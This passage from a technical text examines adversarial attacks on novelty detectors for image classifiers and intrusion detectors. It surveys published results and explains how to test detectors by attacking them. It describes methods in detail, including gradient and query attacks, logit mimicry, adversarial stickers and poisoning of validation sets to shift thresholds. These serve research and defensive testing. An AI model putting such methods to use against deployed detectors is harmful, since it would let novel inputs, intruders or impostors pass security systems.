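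The other premises are easier to judge with numbers. Take again a small colour image with 3,072 values, scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose that a logit changes by an average of 0.05 per unit of each value, upwards for some values and downwards for others. If the network is linear, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 who moves every value in the right direction shifts the logit by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8 .$$

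Suppose the detector uses MLS and accepts any input that scores at least 8.5. Using the full budget, an attacker can raise a novel input's top logit from 8 to 12.8, so the detector accepts it. A rise of 0.5 would be enough, and it takes about a tenth of the budget, or less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Making a known input look novel is harder. Suppose its two highest logits are 12 and 9. If the attacker lowers only the top one by 4.8, to 7.2, the maximum is still 9 and the detector still accepts the input. The attacker has to lower both logits with the same perturbation, but some changes that lower one raise the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class.

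The attacker can still fool the detector in this example. Suppose all 3,072 values affect both logits equally strongly, but only half of them push the two logits in the same direction. By changing that half, the attacker lowers both logits by 2.4, to 9.6 and 6.6. Any change to the other half that lowers the top logit raises the second by the same amount. Lowering the top logit by 1.5 this way brings both to about 8.1, below the threshold, and the detector flags a known input as novel. Each additional logit near the threshold would add a constraint on the attacker.

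An attacker does not face this difficulty with MSP, because strengthening one competing class is enough to make a known input look novel. With the same two logits, and ignoring the rest, the top softmax probability is 0.95. Shifting 1.5 from the top logit to the second makes them equal and lowers the probability to about 0.5.

Some networks also limit how far an attacker can lower the maximum logit. In the networks Dietterich and Guyer trained, each feature's weights sum to almost zero across the classes, so the average logit is almost constant. The maximum logit can't fall below that average, so an attack can at best flatten the logits towards it. This doesn't limit how far an attacker can raise the maximum logit.

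*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the idea that small changes succeed by adding up over many pixels. It argues that adversarial examples exist when a class boundary lies close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions. The worked example is compatible with both explanations. Doubling the image's width and height would give it four times as many values, but if each value then had a quarter of the effect on the logit, the attacker could still move the logit by only 4.8. The attacker's success depends on the distance to the threshold relative to the score's total sensitivity to the pixels. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly states that small perturbations can be enough to fool a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w \cdot x$ when $|w \cdot x|$ is much smaller than the length of $w$.

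A novelty detector often meets this condition because the scores of known and novel inputs overlap even without an attack, which leaves many novel inputs just below the threshold. The objection therefore doesn't refute the premise about small changes, but the number of pixels alone doesn't establish it. Real networks are also not linear, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

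### The test on TinyImageNet

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested the two predictions in a 2023 paper that appeared in conference proceedings in January 2025. They used the TinyImageNet test with 20 known and 180 novel classes, and took the split and the trained network from Vaze and colleagues. The network was a VGG32, a lightweight version of an older convolutional design. It labelled 84.2% of known images correctly, averaged over five choices of the 20 known classes. The attack experiments used the first of these choices, for which MLS had an AUROC of 0.83 on unaltered images.

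To cause false familiarities, Enevoldsen and colleagues maximised one of three quantities: the largest logit, the logarithm of the MSP, or the length of the vector of logits (its 2-norm). To cause false novelties, they minimised the largest logit, the 2-norm or the sum of the exponentiated logits. The last two address the problem in the worked example because they also fall when logits other than the largest are lowered. However, the 2-norm is smallest when every logit is zero, so minimising it pulls negative logits up. The sum of exponentials keeps falling as logits become more negative.

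When they applied the false-novelty attack to every image, lowering only the largest logit reduced the AUROC more than any other objective for budgets below 0.1, although they had expected that it might fail. This is probably because many known images have one logit far above the rest, like the car's 9, 2 and 1 in the earlier example, so the top logit can fall a long way before another one becomes the maximum.

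Each attack had a one-step version, which used FGSM, and an iterated version, which used RPROP, an optimisation method that gives every pixel value its own step size and adjusts it as the attack proceeds. RPROP's perturbations can be sparse, leaving many pixels almost unchanged, which may make them harder to notice.

The most damaging attacks were informed, meaning the attacker knew which images were novel. An informed attacker alters only the novel images to cause false familiarities, or only the known images to cause false novelties. The table gives the AUROC of MLS after each informed attack, with the budget in brackets.

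| Informed attack | One step | Iterated |
|---|---|---|
| False familiarity (novel images altered) | 0.12 (0.07) | 0.01 (0.07) |
| False novelty (known images altered) | 0.34 (0.04) | 0.06 (0.07) |

When Enevoldsen and colleagues altered both groups at once, they reversed the ranking almost perfectly.

The results support both predictions, though the second was too cautious. One-step false-familiarity attacks raised the median score of the novel images above the 99th percentile of the original test scores. False-novelty attacks could not push the median score of the known images below the 1st percentile, so raising the maximum logit was easier than lowering it. But a known image only has to score below the threshold, not below almost every other image, to be flagged as novel. The AUROC was 0.06, so most known images ended up scoring below most novel ones.

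According to the paper's text, the iterated attacks did better at the same or a smaller budget, but its figure shows a larger budget for the iterated false-novelty attack. Some of the fall from 0.34 to 0.06 in the table may come from that larger budget. The two false-familiarity attacks had equal budgets, so that comparison is fair.

The paper also doesn't state the scale of its pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.07 is about 18 of the 255 steps, more than twice the 8 steps in the worked example. If the network first divides pixel values by their standard deviation, which is usually around a quarter of the full range, the same budget is four or five steps.

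The experiment covers one dataset and one network, and Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that other datasets, networks and scores such as MSP need testing.

### Attackers who treat every image alike

An uninformed attacker doesn't know which images are novel and applies the same kind of attack to all of them. This reverses which of the two attacks is more effective. One-step false-familiarity attacks left the ranking largely intact, while false-novelty attacks destroyed it.

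The false-familiarity attack preserves the ranking because it raises the scores of known images too. If a known image scores 12 and a novel one scores 8, and both gain 4.8, they end up at 16.8 and 12.8, so the known image still ranks higher. The false-novelty attack lowers the scores of known images more than those of novel ones. If the known image falls by 6 and the novel one by 1, their scores become 6 and 7 and the order reverses. Enevoldsen and colleagues infer this difference from the score distributions. The Familiarity Hypothesis may explain it, since a known image has more familiar features for the attack to suppress.

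If known and novel images react differently to an attack, a detector could attack each input itself and measure the reaction. An earlier method, ODIN, similarly alters each input slightly to raise its MSP before scoring it. Enevoldsen and colleagues defined an adversarial reaction score as the maximum logit after an attack minus the maximum logit before it. They tried all their objectives, both directions of attack and a range of budgets. The best combination, a one-step false-novelty attack using the 2-norm and a budget of 0.051, had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of plain MLS.

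The reaction score failed to improve on MLS because it added little new information. Known and novel images with the same maximum logit reacted almost identically. The figure of 0.81 was the best result from many combinations, so it might well be lower on new images.

### Why a stable ranking does not protect a fixed threshold

Uninformed false-familiarity attacks leave the ranking stable, but they can still fool a deployed detector because it compares each score with a fixed threshold. In the example above, the novel image's score rises from 8 to 12.8 and passes a threshold of 8.5, although the image still ranks below the known one.

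Enevoldsen and colleagues don't report how many attacked images would pass a fixed threshold, but their medians imply a minimum for novel images. A threshold set to accept 95% of unaltered known images would lie far below the 99th percentile of the original scores. The false-familiarity attack raised the median novel image's score above that percentile, so the detector would accept more than half of the attacked novel images.

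The AUROC values give a tighter estimate. Consider every pair in which the detector accepts the known image and flags the novel one. The known image has the higher score in all these pairs, so they count towards the AUROC. If the detector accepts 95% of known images, then

$$0.95 \times (\text{share of novel images flagged}) \leq \text{AUROC} .$$

With an AUROC of 0.12, the detector accepts at least 87.4% of the altered novel images. After the iterated attack, with an AUROC of 0.01, it accepts about 99%. These figures come from informed attacks, but an uninformed attacker with the same method, objective and budget would get the same share of novel images accepted. The attacker alters each image separately, so a novel image receives the same perturbation whether or not the known ones are also altered.

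For an operator mainly worried about missing novel objects, AUROC can therefore make the less harmful of the two uninformed attacks look worse. The false-familiarity attack largely preserves the ranking of images by score but causes the detector to miss most novel images. The false-novelty attack destroys that ranking, but it also lowers the novel images' scores, so the detector generally still flags the ones it flagged before. The damage is then unnecessary review of known images.

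*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) measured how often detectors accept novel images at a fixed threshold. The team trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, set each detector to accept 95% of known inputs, and used PGD to attack 1,000 novel images from each of several collections, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The attacker knew the whole system and aimed to have each image accepted and given a chosen wrong label. Before the attack, ODIN accepted between 18% and 30% of the images in four collections, one of handwritten digits and three of different kinds of photographs. After the attack, it accepted 100% in all four, always with the attacker's chosen label. The attack was less effective on images of uniform random noise, of which ODIN accepted 73%.

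### Objections about the attacker

The experiments so far assume an attacker who can compute gradients, but many real attackers can't see the network's parameters. In the worked example, if the attacker changes each value by the full budget but picks the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.09 instead of 4.8. Ordinary sensor noise mostly cancels in the same way, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

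However, an attacker doesn't need perfect gradients. Suppose the attacker trains a substitute network whose gradients have the right sign for 60% of the values and the wrong sign for the other 40%. If all the values matter equally, the logit still rises by a fifth of 4.8, which takes the novel input from 8 to almost 9, past the threshold of 8.5. Having the right sign for a little over 55% of the values would be enough.

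Attacks developed on a substitute model work in practice against classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that a significant fraction of the examples that fool one model also fool another, and that an attacker who can send queries can use optimisation methods that need no gradients. *HALO* (2025) tried both approaches on novelty detectors. Success against classifiers doesn't establish how often these attacks will work on detectors, because passing a detector's threshold is a different task from changing a classifier's label.

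The parameters may also be public. Many developers start from a published network, and Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked a network whose weights they had downloaded. Keeping the parameters secret makes an attack harder, but an operator who relies on secrecy has to be sure that the attacker can't obtain a similar network.

Another objection, that nobody has a reason to attack, is reasonable for many uses, such as a classifier that sorts a museum's own insect photographs. For such a system, the natural errors described in the previous section matter much more than the worst case over all perturbations. Motives are easier to find in security. *Exploiting Adversarial Learning and Topology Augmentation for Open-Set Visual Recognition* (Zuccarà et al., 2025) mentions biometric authentication as an application in which an open-set system faces adversaries. A false familiarity could let a stranger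 in under an enrolled person's name. Someone who wants to disrupt the system could cause false novelties, which lock out enrolled users or overload the staff who check flagged inputs.

Whether anyone has a motive to fool the detector therefore depends on the application, but the motive doesn't affect how easily they could change the score. An operator can accept that logit scores are easy to fool and still decide that nobody will try.

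### Objections about visibility and other detectors

At very large budgets, the images altered by Enevoldsen and colleagues received nearly random scores, but they point out that large perturbations are visible. A person could therefore catch an attack that only worked at such budgets. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed that much smaller changes can be enough. Fort attacked a large vision transformer that had to tell the classes of CIFAR-100 from those of CIFAR-10. With a budget of 1/255, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.943 to 0.275. That budget is the smallest step a pixel value can take in an ordinary image file, which is far too small to see.

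The experiment used only 128 novel images, but the small sample can't explain such a large fall. The result also shows that larger, newer networks can have this weakness. The transformer took enlarged images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the attacker could alter 442,368 values, 144 times as many as in the worked example. Fort also found that lower-resolution images made detection more robust. This fits the premise that small changes add up across pixels, although resolution can affect a network in other ways.

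Even a visible perturbation may go unnoticed, because operators often install a detector so that people only have to look at the inputs it flags. Nobody may ever see a novel input that the detector wrongly accepts as familiar. An attacker who only needs some input to be accepted also has no particular image to preserve, and can start from whichever one works best. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) defines open-world attacks as ones that can start from any point in the input space, including images unlike anything in the training data. An attacker who has to get a specific object past a camera has less freedom, so limits on visible changes matter more in that case.

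The last objection, which the evidence supports, is that small perturbations can also fool detectors that don't use logit scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that small changes to known and novel inputs easily fool common detectors of several kinds. Song and colleagues tested six detectors, including one that measures distances between features. On photographs, every one accepted more than 80% of the attacked novel images.

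Attacks that don't target the detector can also make it fail. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on four networks trained on ImageNet, using images altered to change the classifier's response. Several strong detectors did little better than chance on at least one network, and different detectors failed on different networks.

This objection doesn't refute the prediction that logit scores are easy to fool, but it makes successful attacks weaker evidence for the explanation behind it. Dietterich and Guyer expected attacks to work because the detector relies on familiar features, which an attacker can amplify. But an attacker with gradients can manipulate any score that changes smoothly with the pixels, whatever the score measures. If detectors that don't use logits are also easy to fool, attacks on logit scores give little specific support to the Familiarity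 Hypothesis.

Replacing the logits with another score therefore doesn't by itself protect a detector, although the choice of score can change how much damage a given attack budget does. In Fort's experiment, at a budget of 1/255, MSP lost 67 points of AUROC, a standard feature distance lost 57, and a modified version of that distance lost 25.

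## Testing a detector by attacking it

A detector may withstand an attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak, and the results look equally good either way. A test is only informative if the attack is close to the strongest one a real attacker could mount.

### Describing the attacker

The tester first has to decide what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want the detector to accept a novel input as familiar, to flag a familiar input as novel, or to make either error. An attacker who wants a novel input accepted may also need it to receive a particular label, which is harder than getting it accepted under any label.

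Some attackers have the model's parameters. Others have a similar model, or see the scores the detector returns, or see only whether it accepts or flags each input. The attacker's budget limits how much they can change an input and, if they have to query the detector, how many queries they can make.

Attackers also differ in which parts of the input they control. *HALO* gives the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when fog makes the road look unfamiliar. An attacker who has broken into the camera feed can alter every pixel, while someone standing beside the road can alter only the scene in front of the camera. A limit on how much each pixel value can change is a poor model of the second attacker.

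### Matching the objective to the score

An attack should raise or lower a quantity that moves with the score the detector compares to a threshold. Detectors compute their scores differently, so the attack has to change with the detector, as *HALO* points out.

The earlier photograph of a car, with logits of 9, 2 and 1 for car, bus and lorry, shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose, for simplicity, that an attacker can move each logit independently by up to 5. The MSP detector accepts images that score at least 0.9, and the MLS and energy detectors accept images that score at least 5.

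| Attacker's objective | Logits | MSP | MLS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9, 2, 1 | 0.9988 | 9 | 9.00 |
| Change the label | 4, 7, 1 | 0.950 | 7 | 7.05 |
| Lower MSP | 7, 6.9, 1 | 0.524 | 7 | 7.65 |
| Lower the energy score | 4, −3, −4 | 0.9988 | 4 | 4.00 |

The label attack makes the classifier classify the car as a bus, but all three detectors still accept the photograph. Lowering MSP fools only the MSP detector, while lowering the energy score fools the energy and MLS detectors without changing MSP. A tester who used only the label attack would wrongly conclude that all three detectors are robust.

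*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) found this mistake in the published evaluation of a defence called OSAD, whose developers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. On CIFAR-10, OSAD's AUROC was 0.813 under an attack on the classifier but only 0.544 under an attack on the detection score. The classifier's accuracy was 0.419 under the first attack and 0.777 under the second, so each attack did far more damage to the part it targeted.

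Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, wrote a separate objective for each family of detector. Against the Mahalanobis detector, which combines distances from several layers of the network, the attack targets the combined distance score. Some detectors have one or more extra classes for unknown inputs, and there the attack lowers the probability of those classes. Against softmax detectors, it pushes a novel image's class probabilities away from equality by maximising

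$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k = S_{\text{energy}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k .$$

The right-hand side, which follows from the definition of softmax, is the energy score minus the average logit. In the networks that Dietterich and Guyer trained, the average logit is almost constant, so this attack would also raise the energy score. A large enough rise must also raise MLS, because the energy score never exceeds MLS by more than $\log K$. No such identity connects the objective to a distance in feature space, so a softmax attack that fails against a Mahalanobis detector is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

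For known images, the attacker wants the opposite. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the ALOE defence in 2020, push all the class probabilities of a known image towards equality. An attack that follows the gradient of MSP directly can get stuck at a tie between two classes. With logits of 7 and 6.9, lowering the larger one soon makes the other the largest, and the attack may alternate between them without making much progress. Flattening the whole distribution avoids this, so it can be a better objective than the score itself.

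### Running the attack

The tester lowers the scores of the known inputs, raises those of the novel inputs and saves both sets of scores. Comparing the two sets then gives the AUROC for the test with both groups altered, without further attacks.

That combined AUROC is a severe measure. If an attack can move any score by 4.8, it can lower a known input's score from 12 to 7.2 and raise a novel input's score from 8 to 12.8. This changes the gap between them by 9.6, which is why Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the attack budget as effectively doubled.

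If only one direction is tested, the choice of direction can also change which detector looks better. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked detectors built on a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. When they altered only the novel images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.495 and MSP had 0.172. When they altered only the known images, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.136 and MSP 0.448. Someone worried about novel objects being hidden would therefore prefer the Mahalanobis distance, while someone worried about false alarms would prefer MSP.

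The attack should take many steps from several random starting points, and the tester should keep the most damaging result for each input. If each start succeeded independently 30% of the time, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller, because different starts tend to fail on the same inputs. The tester should increase the number of steps and starts until the results stop changing. *HALO* also describes AutoAttack, a set of four independent attacks that researchers widely consider more reliable than PGD alone.

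Two checks can expose a broken attack. First, its success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because an attacker can always leave part of a larger budget unused. Second, an attacker without the parameters should do no better than one who has them. If perturbations copied from another model do more damage than a white-box attack, the detector's gradients are probably misleading the attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used copied perturbations partly to check for this problem.

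The tester then repeats the attack on the full deployed system, including any resizing, added noise and second detector. The ALOE paper's attack on the Mahalanobis detector left out the step in which the detector slightly alters its input, so the results may understate the damage such an attack can do.

However, attacking the full system can be less effective than attacking only part of it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, built a detector that scores several noisy copies of each input. They attacked it once through the noise and once by targeting the underlying score as if there were no noise. The attack through the noise did less damage, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. That test used only five noisy copies per image, and a better-tuned attack might do more damage. A tester should try both attacks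 and count an input as fooling the detector if either one gets it past the full system.

### Reporting the result

For each budget, starting with zero, a report should give the AUROC, the share of novel inputs accepted and the share of known inputs flagged. It should calculate both shares at the threshold the operator will deploy, set on unaltered data and then kept fixed.

The FPR95 in many papers doesn't meet that condition. When an attack alters known images, the usual calculation sets a new threshold that accepts 95% of the altered images. A deployed detector would keep its old threshold and flag many of them as novel. If the attack alters only novel images, the threshold stays the same, and FPR95 is the share of those images that a deployed detector with a 95% threshold would accept.

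AUROC can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. One attack in the ATOM paper altered novel images at a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, MSP accepted 100.00% of the altered images and ODIN accepted 99.99%, yet MSP had an AUROC of 0.138 and ODIN had 0.002, which makes MSP look more robust. Rounding probably explains the difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax probability becomes exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by about 17. Some known images and many altered novel ones would then tie at 1, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000 before applying softmax, so its scores don't round to 1.

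### Results for undefended detectors

The ALOE paper attacked both known and novel images, using ten steps and a budget of only 1/255. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.103 for MSP, from 0.939 to 0.285 for ODIN and from 0.885 to 0.325 for the Mahalanobis detector. The ranking after the attack is unreliable because the attack matched MSP better than the other two: it did not account for the temperature and input change in ODIN or the input change in the Mahalanobis detector.

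On a traffic sign dataset, MSP still had an AUROC of 0.733 after the same attack. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the altered signs would also have accepted 97.6% of the altered novel images, so the detector would have been useless at that threshold.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues raised the attack budget to 8/255 and tested existing detectors and defences against novel images from eight collections. When the attacker altered both the familiar and the novel images, almost every method did worse than chance on CIFAR-10, including defences trained on altered images. MSP on the vision transformer fell from 0.975 to 0.002. Several defended detectors stayed above chance (0.5) when the attacker altered only one group, so the worse-than-chance results are partly due to altering both.

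Stoica and colleagues attacked one group at a time at three budgets, which shows more clearly how the damage grows with the budget. They used 40 steps of PGD against a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The table gives AUROC averaged over six collections of novel images. The fDBD score estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

| Known classes and score | Novel raised, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Known lowered, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
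|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 | 0.684 | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 | 0.723 | 0.512 | 0.208 |
| CIFAR-10, fDBD | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 | 0.762 | 0.589 | 0.355 |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 0.431 | 0.218 | 0.057 | 0.497 | 0.324 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 0.474 | 0.227 | 0.052 | 0.488 | 0.205 | 0.021 |

At 2/255, the CIFAR-10 detectors still rank known images above altered novel ones more often than not. But at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, MSP accepts 92.6% of the altered novel images and the energy score accepts 93.8%. At 4/255, both accept more than 99%. For an operator worried about accepting novel images as known, both detectors have failed by 2/255, long before the AUROC gets near zero.

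The AUROC of 0.578 at 2/255 looks much better than the 0.103 that the ALOE paper reported at half that budget. The main reason is probably that the ALOE paper altered both groups, although the networks and novel images also differed.

On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of novel images did more damage than lowering the scores of known ones at every budget, as in the experiment by Enevoldsen and colleagues. But for the energy score on CIFAR-100, lowering the scores of known images did more damage at both 4/255 and 8/255.

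In the earlier worked example, MSP was the easier score to lower. But in Stoica and colleagues' attacks at 8/255, it was more robust than the energy score on both datasets. They followed the gradient of each score itself, so their attack on MSP may have got stuck at ties between classes. If so, their figures overstate MSP's robustness to being lowered, and an attack that flattens the whole distribution would show by how much.

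### Whether the logits reveal an attack

Novelty detectors can miss most images that attackers alter to change the classifier's label. The ALOE paper tested detectors on such images at a budget of 1/255, with thresholds that flagged 5% of unaltered known images. On CIFAR-10, MSP flagged 10.8% of the altered images, the Mahalanobis detector 7.1% and ODIN 4.0%. On CIFAR-100, MSP flagged only 0.06%, so it rated the altered images as more familiar than unaltered ones. This is probably because the attack keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong class after the label has changed.

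Chen and colleagues argue that a detector should accept these images, because a slightly altered car is still a car and so belongs to a known class. This is reasonable, but it means the detector offers little protection against wrong labels.

Other statistics of the logits might do better, such as an unusually large gap between the top two. An attacker who knows the statistic can respond with logit mimicry, which means choosing the perturbation so that the logits resemble those of an ordinary image. To pass a car off as a bus, the attacker takes the logits $b_k$ of a typical bus photograph and minimises

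$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f_k(x+\delta) - b_k\big)^2 .$$

If the sum reaches zero, no test that uses only these logits can tell the altered car from the real bus. The attacker only needs to get the sum close enough to zero to pass the threshold. A defender could check how the logits change when the detector adds noise to the image, but the attacker can include noisy copies in the sum. A logit statistic may therefore catch attackers who don't know about it. If a test leaves the statistic out of the attack's objective, it measures only how well the detector catches those attackers.

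### Attackers with less access

To test transfer, the tester attacks a separate model and feeds the altered inputs to the detector being tested. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did this with perturbations from seven other models, but only against ATD, their own defended detector. They used FGSM because single-step perturbations tend to transfer better. ATD's AUROC stayed at 0.865 or above, compared with 0.693 under a white-box attack. Stoica and colleagues report that black-box attacks with budgets of up to 8/255 could not reliably fool their defended detector, but they give no figures. Neither result shows how well an undefended detector would perform.

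A much simpler attack in the ATOM paper needs no gradients and no second model. The attacker makes 75 copies of a novel image by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated weather, at five strengths each. The attacker then submits the copy with the highest familiarity score. The table shows the percentage of novel images that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known CIFAR-10 images.

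| Detector | Unaltered | Best of 75 copies | White-box attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ODIN | 21.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 27.0 | 91.9 | 95.1 |

Picking the best copy worked almost as well as using the parameters. MSP accepted every selected copy, although its AUROC against them was still 0.584.

The attacker doesn't need to see the scores. The highest-scoring copy passes whenever any copy does, so someone who sees only the decisions can submit the copies one by one until the detector accepts one. The corruptions have no limit per pixel, so a person looking at the image would probably notice the stronger ones, and an operator who keeps logs might notice dozens of versions of the same picture. Without such checks, keeping the parameters secret would have protected these detectors very little.

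Physical attacks change the object itself, for example with a sticker. The change is often large but covers a small area. In the earlier example of an image with 3,072 values, a sticker over 5% of the picture covers about 154 of them. If each value moves by half its range and changes the logit by 0.05 per unit, the total is

$$154 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \approx 3.9 .$$

That is a little less than the 4.8 that the attacker gained by changing every value by 8/255, although a linear estimate is less trustworthy for such large changes. The sticker also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. A tester can account for this by simulating many random versions of the scene and choosing the pattern with the best average score. The tester should then print and photograph the pattern, since the simulation may leave out something the camera does.

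In a poisoning attack, the attacker puts altered data into the training or validation set before deployment. Training images that carry a small mark and the label "car" can teach the network to give a high car logit to anything with that mark. The detector would then accept a marked shed, even though it would flag the same shed without the mark. A tester can check for this by adding such images to the training set, retraining the classifier and comparing the detector's scores on novel objects with and without the mark.

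The validation set is an easier target, because a few images there can move the threshold without changing the network. Suppose an operator has 1,000 known images and sets the threshold to accept 95% of them, so the detector flags the 50 with the lowest scores. An attacker then adds 50 images with extremely low scores. To accept 95% of the 1,050 images, the detector now flags the 52 lowest, and 50 of those are the attacker's. The threshold has dropped so far that only two genuine images fall below it, so the detector accepts 99.8% of known inputs and many more novel ones than before. The AUROC on clean test data doesn't change, so the attack would show up only in the error rates at the deployed threshold.

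### Network intrusion detection

In network security, the inputs are often tables of measurements instead of images. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested four intrusion detectors on recorded network traffic. Two of them, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. Each detector classifies a flow, which is a summary of one network connection, as benign or as an attack. The threshold flags 1% of benign flows.

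Zaro allowed the attacker to change 42 of a flow's 82 features. An attacker can choose the number, size and timing of the packets they send, but not how the victim's server replies, so Zaro left the features of the replies alone, along with protocol fields and connection flags. A budget of 0.2 roughly doubles a typical feature. A budget of 0.5 multiplies it by five, and Zaro treats this larger budget as a stress test.

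Changing the features separately can produce impossible traffic. Bytes per second, for example, must equal total bytes divided by duration. Depending on the attack and budget, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke such a rule. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step, and the conclusions stayed the same.

The table shows the percentage of attack flows that each detector flagged. The worst case is the lowest percentage under any attack with a budget of up to 0.2. For the last column, Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans, and measured the percentage of that family it flagged. He repeated this for six families and averaged the results.

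| Detector | Worst case, up to 0.2 | Transferred PGD, 0.5 | Score queries, 0.5 | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 75.8 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 97.4 | 66.7 | 22.8 |

The query attack changes one feature at a time and keeps the change if the detector's attack score falls. It goes through the 42 features twice and can try both directions each time, so it needs at most about 168 queries per flow. Two passes over an image with 3,072 values would take about 12,000 queries. Zaro notes that deployed systems rarely return scores or allow unlimited queries.

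At a budget of 0.5, the query attack reduced the neural networks' detection more than white-box PGD, which left it at 22.0% for the convolutional network and 82.4% for the FT-Transformer. This could mean that PGD, which ran for ten steps, was too weak. But the comparison isn't quite fair because the two attacks used different samples of flows. Two rare families on which the neural networks were least robust made up 11% of the flows in the query test but under 2% in the PGD test.

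None of the attacks had much effect on the tree-based detectors. Zaro confirmed this with an exact search, which proved that for at least 99.8% of the tested flows, no allowed change within a budget of 0.2 could hide the flow from the random forest. This may be because the trees rely on features the attacker can't change, but Zaro hasn't verified that. Attackers on image classifiers usually face no such restriction, so we can't infer much from these results about how robust an image detector would be.

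Detectors that were robust to altered versions of known attacks weren't necessarily good at detecting new ones. Their worst-case detection rates on altered attacks were 24 to 72 percentage points higher than their rates on unseen families. The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust, but XGBoost detected only about half as much of the traffic from unseen families. An altered flow stays close to the original attack, while a new kind of attack can look quite different. Three of the detectors showed the same pattern on a second traffic dataset, with gaps of 16 to 68 points.

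A simple novelty detector didn't close the gap. Zaro retrained the two tree-based models to name each known attack family and had them also flag any flow they labelled benign with a low MSP. The random forest caught 67.0% of the unseen families, which was worse than before, and XGBoost caught 52.7%, which was better. Two detectors trained only on benign traffic caught 10.5% and 4.6%. Ordinary traffic contains many odd but harmless flows, so a detector that can falsely flag only 1% of benign flows has to let most unusual traffic through.

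The detector's AUROC was 0.949 on port scans absent from XGBoost's training data, but it flagged only 10% of them. Results also varied between training runs. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of a botnet family absent from its training data in one run and none in the other four, so a tester who trained it only once could have reported either figure.

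## Adding scores computed from features

A classifier's final layer reduces the features to one logit per class, and a logit score then reduces the logits to a single number. Both steps lose information. A second score computed from the features can recover some of it, and may detect a novel object or an attack that the first score misses.

The final layer can discard much of the information in the features. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features but only ten final-layer weight vectors, which span at most ten dimensions. The features can therefore change in at least 502 other dimensions without affecting any logit. If the Familiarity Hypothesis is right and logits mainly reflect the absence of familiar features, those dimensions are a natural place to look for signs of novelty.

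Suppose a classifier uses two features and has the weight vectors (1, 0) for cars and (−1, 0) for lorries, with no biases, so the second feature has no effect on the logits. The four cars in its training set have the features (3, 1.5), (3, 2.5), (7, 1.5) and (7, 2.5), which average (5, 2). The four lorries have the same features except that the first is negative. If a garden shed has the features (5, 5), its logits are 5 and −5, the same as an average car's, so no score computed from the logits can separate the two. A score that uses the second feature can, because the shed's value is 5 and no training example's was above 2.5.

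### OpenMax and the pattern of the logits

OpenMax compares an input's whole set of logits with the average set for a class, so it recovers only the information lost in the second step and would still miss the shed. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* describes OpenMax as using the "penultimate layer", but the values it takes from that layer are the logits.

The method relies on the logits of related classes rising together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. A synthetic image designed to raise the hammerhead logit usually lacks this pattern.

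To build the detector, OpenMax averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class and measures each vector's distance from its class average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances in each class. The fitted distribution gives a number $F_k(d)$ between 0 and 1 for any distance $d$ from the average of class $k$. This number is near 0 for an ordinary distance and near 1 for a distance that even unusual members of the class rarely reach.

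For a new input, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest logits and moves part of each logit to an added "unknown" class. If class $k$ has rank $i$ and the input lies at distance $d_k$ from its average, then

$$\hat f_k = f_k\left(1 - \frac{10-i}{10}\,F_k(d_k)\right), \qquad \hat f_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k \big(f_k - \hat f_k\big).$$

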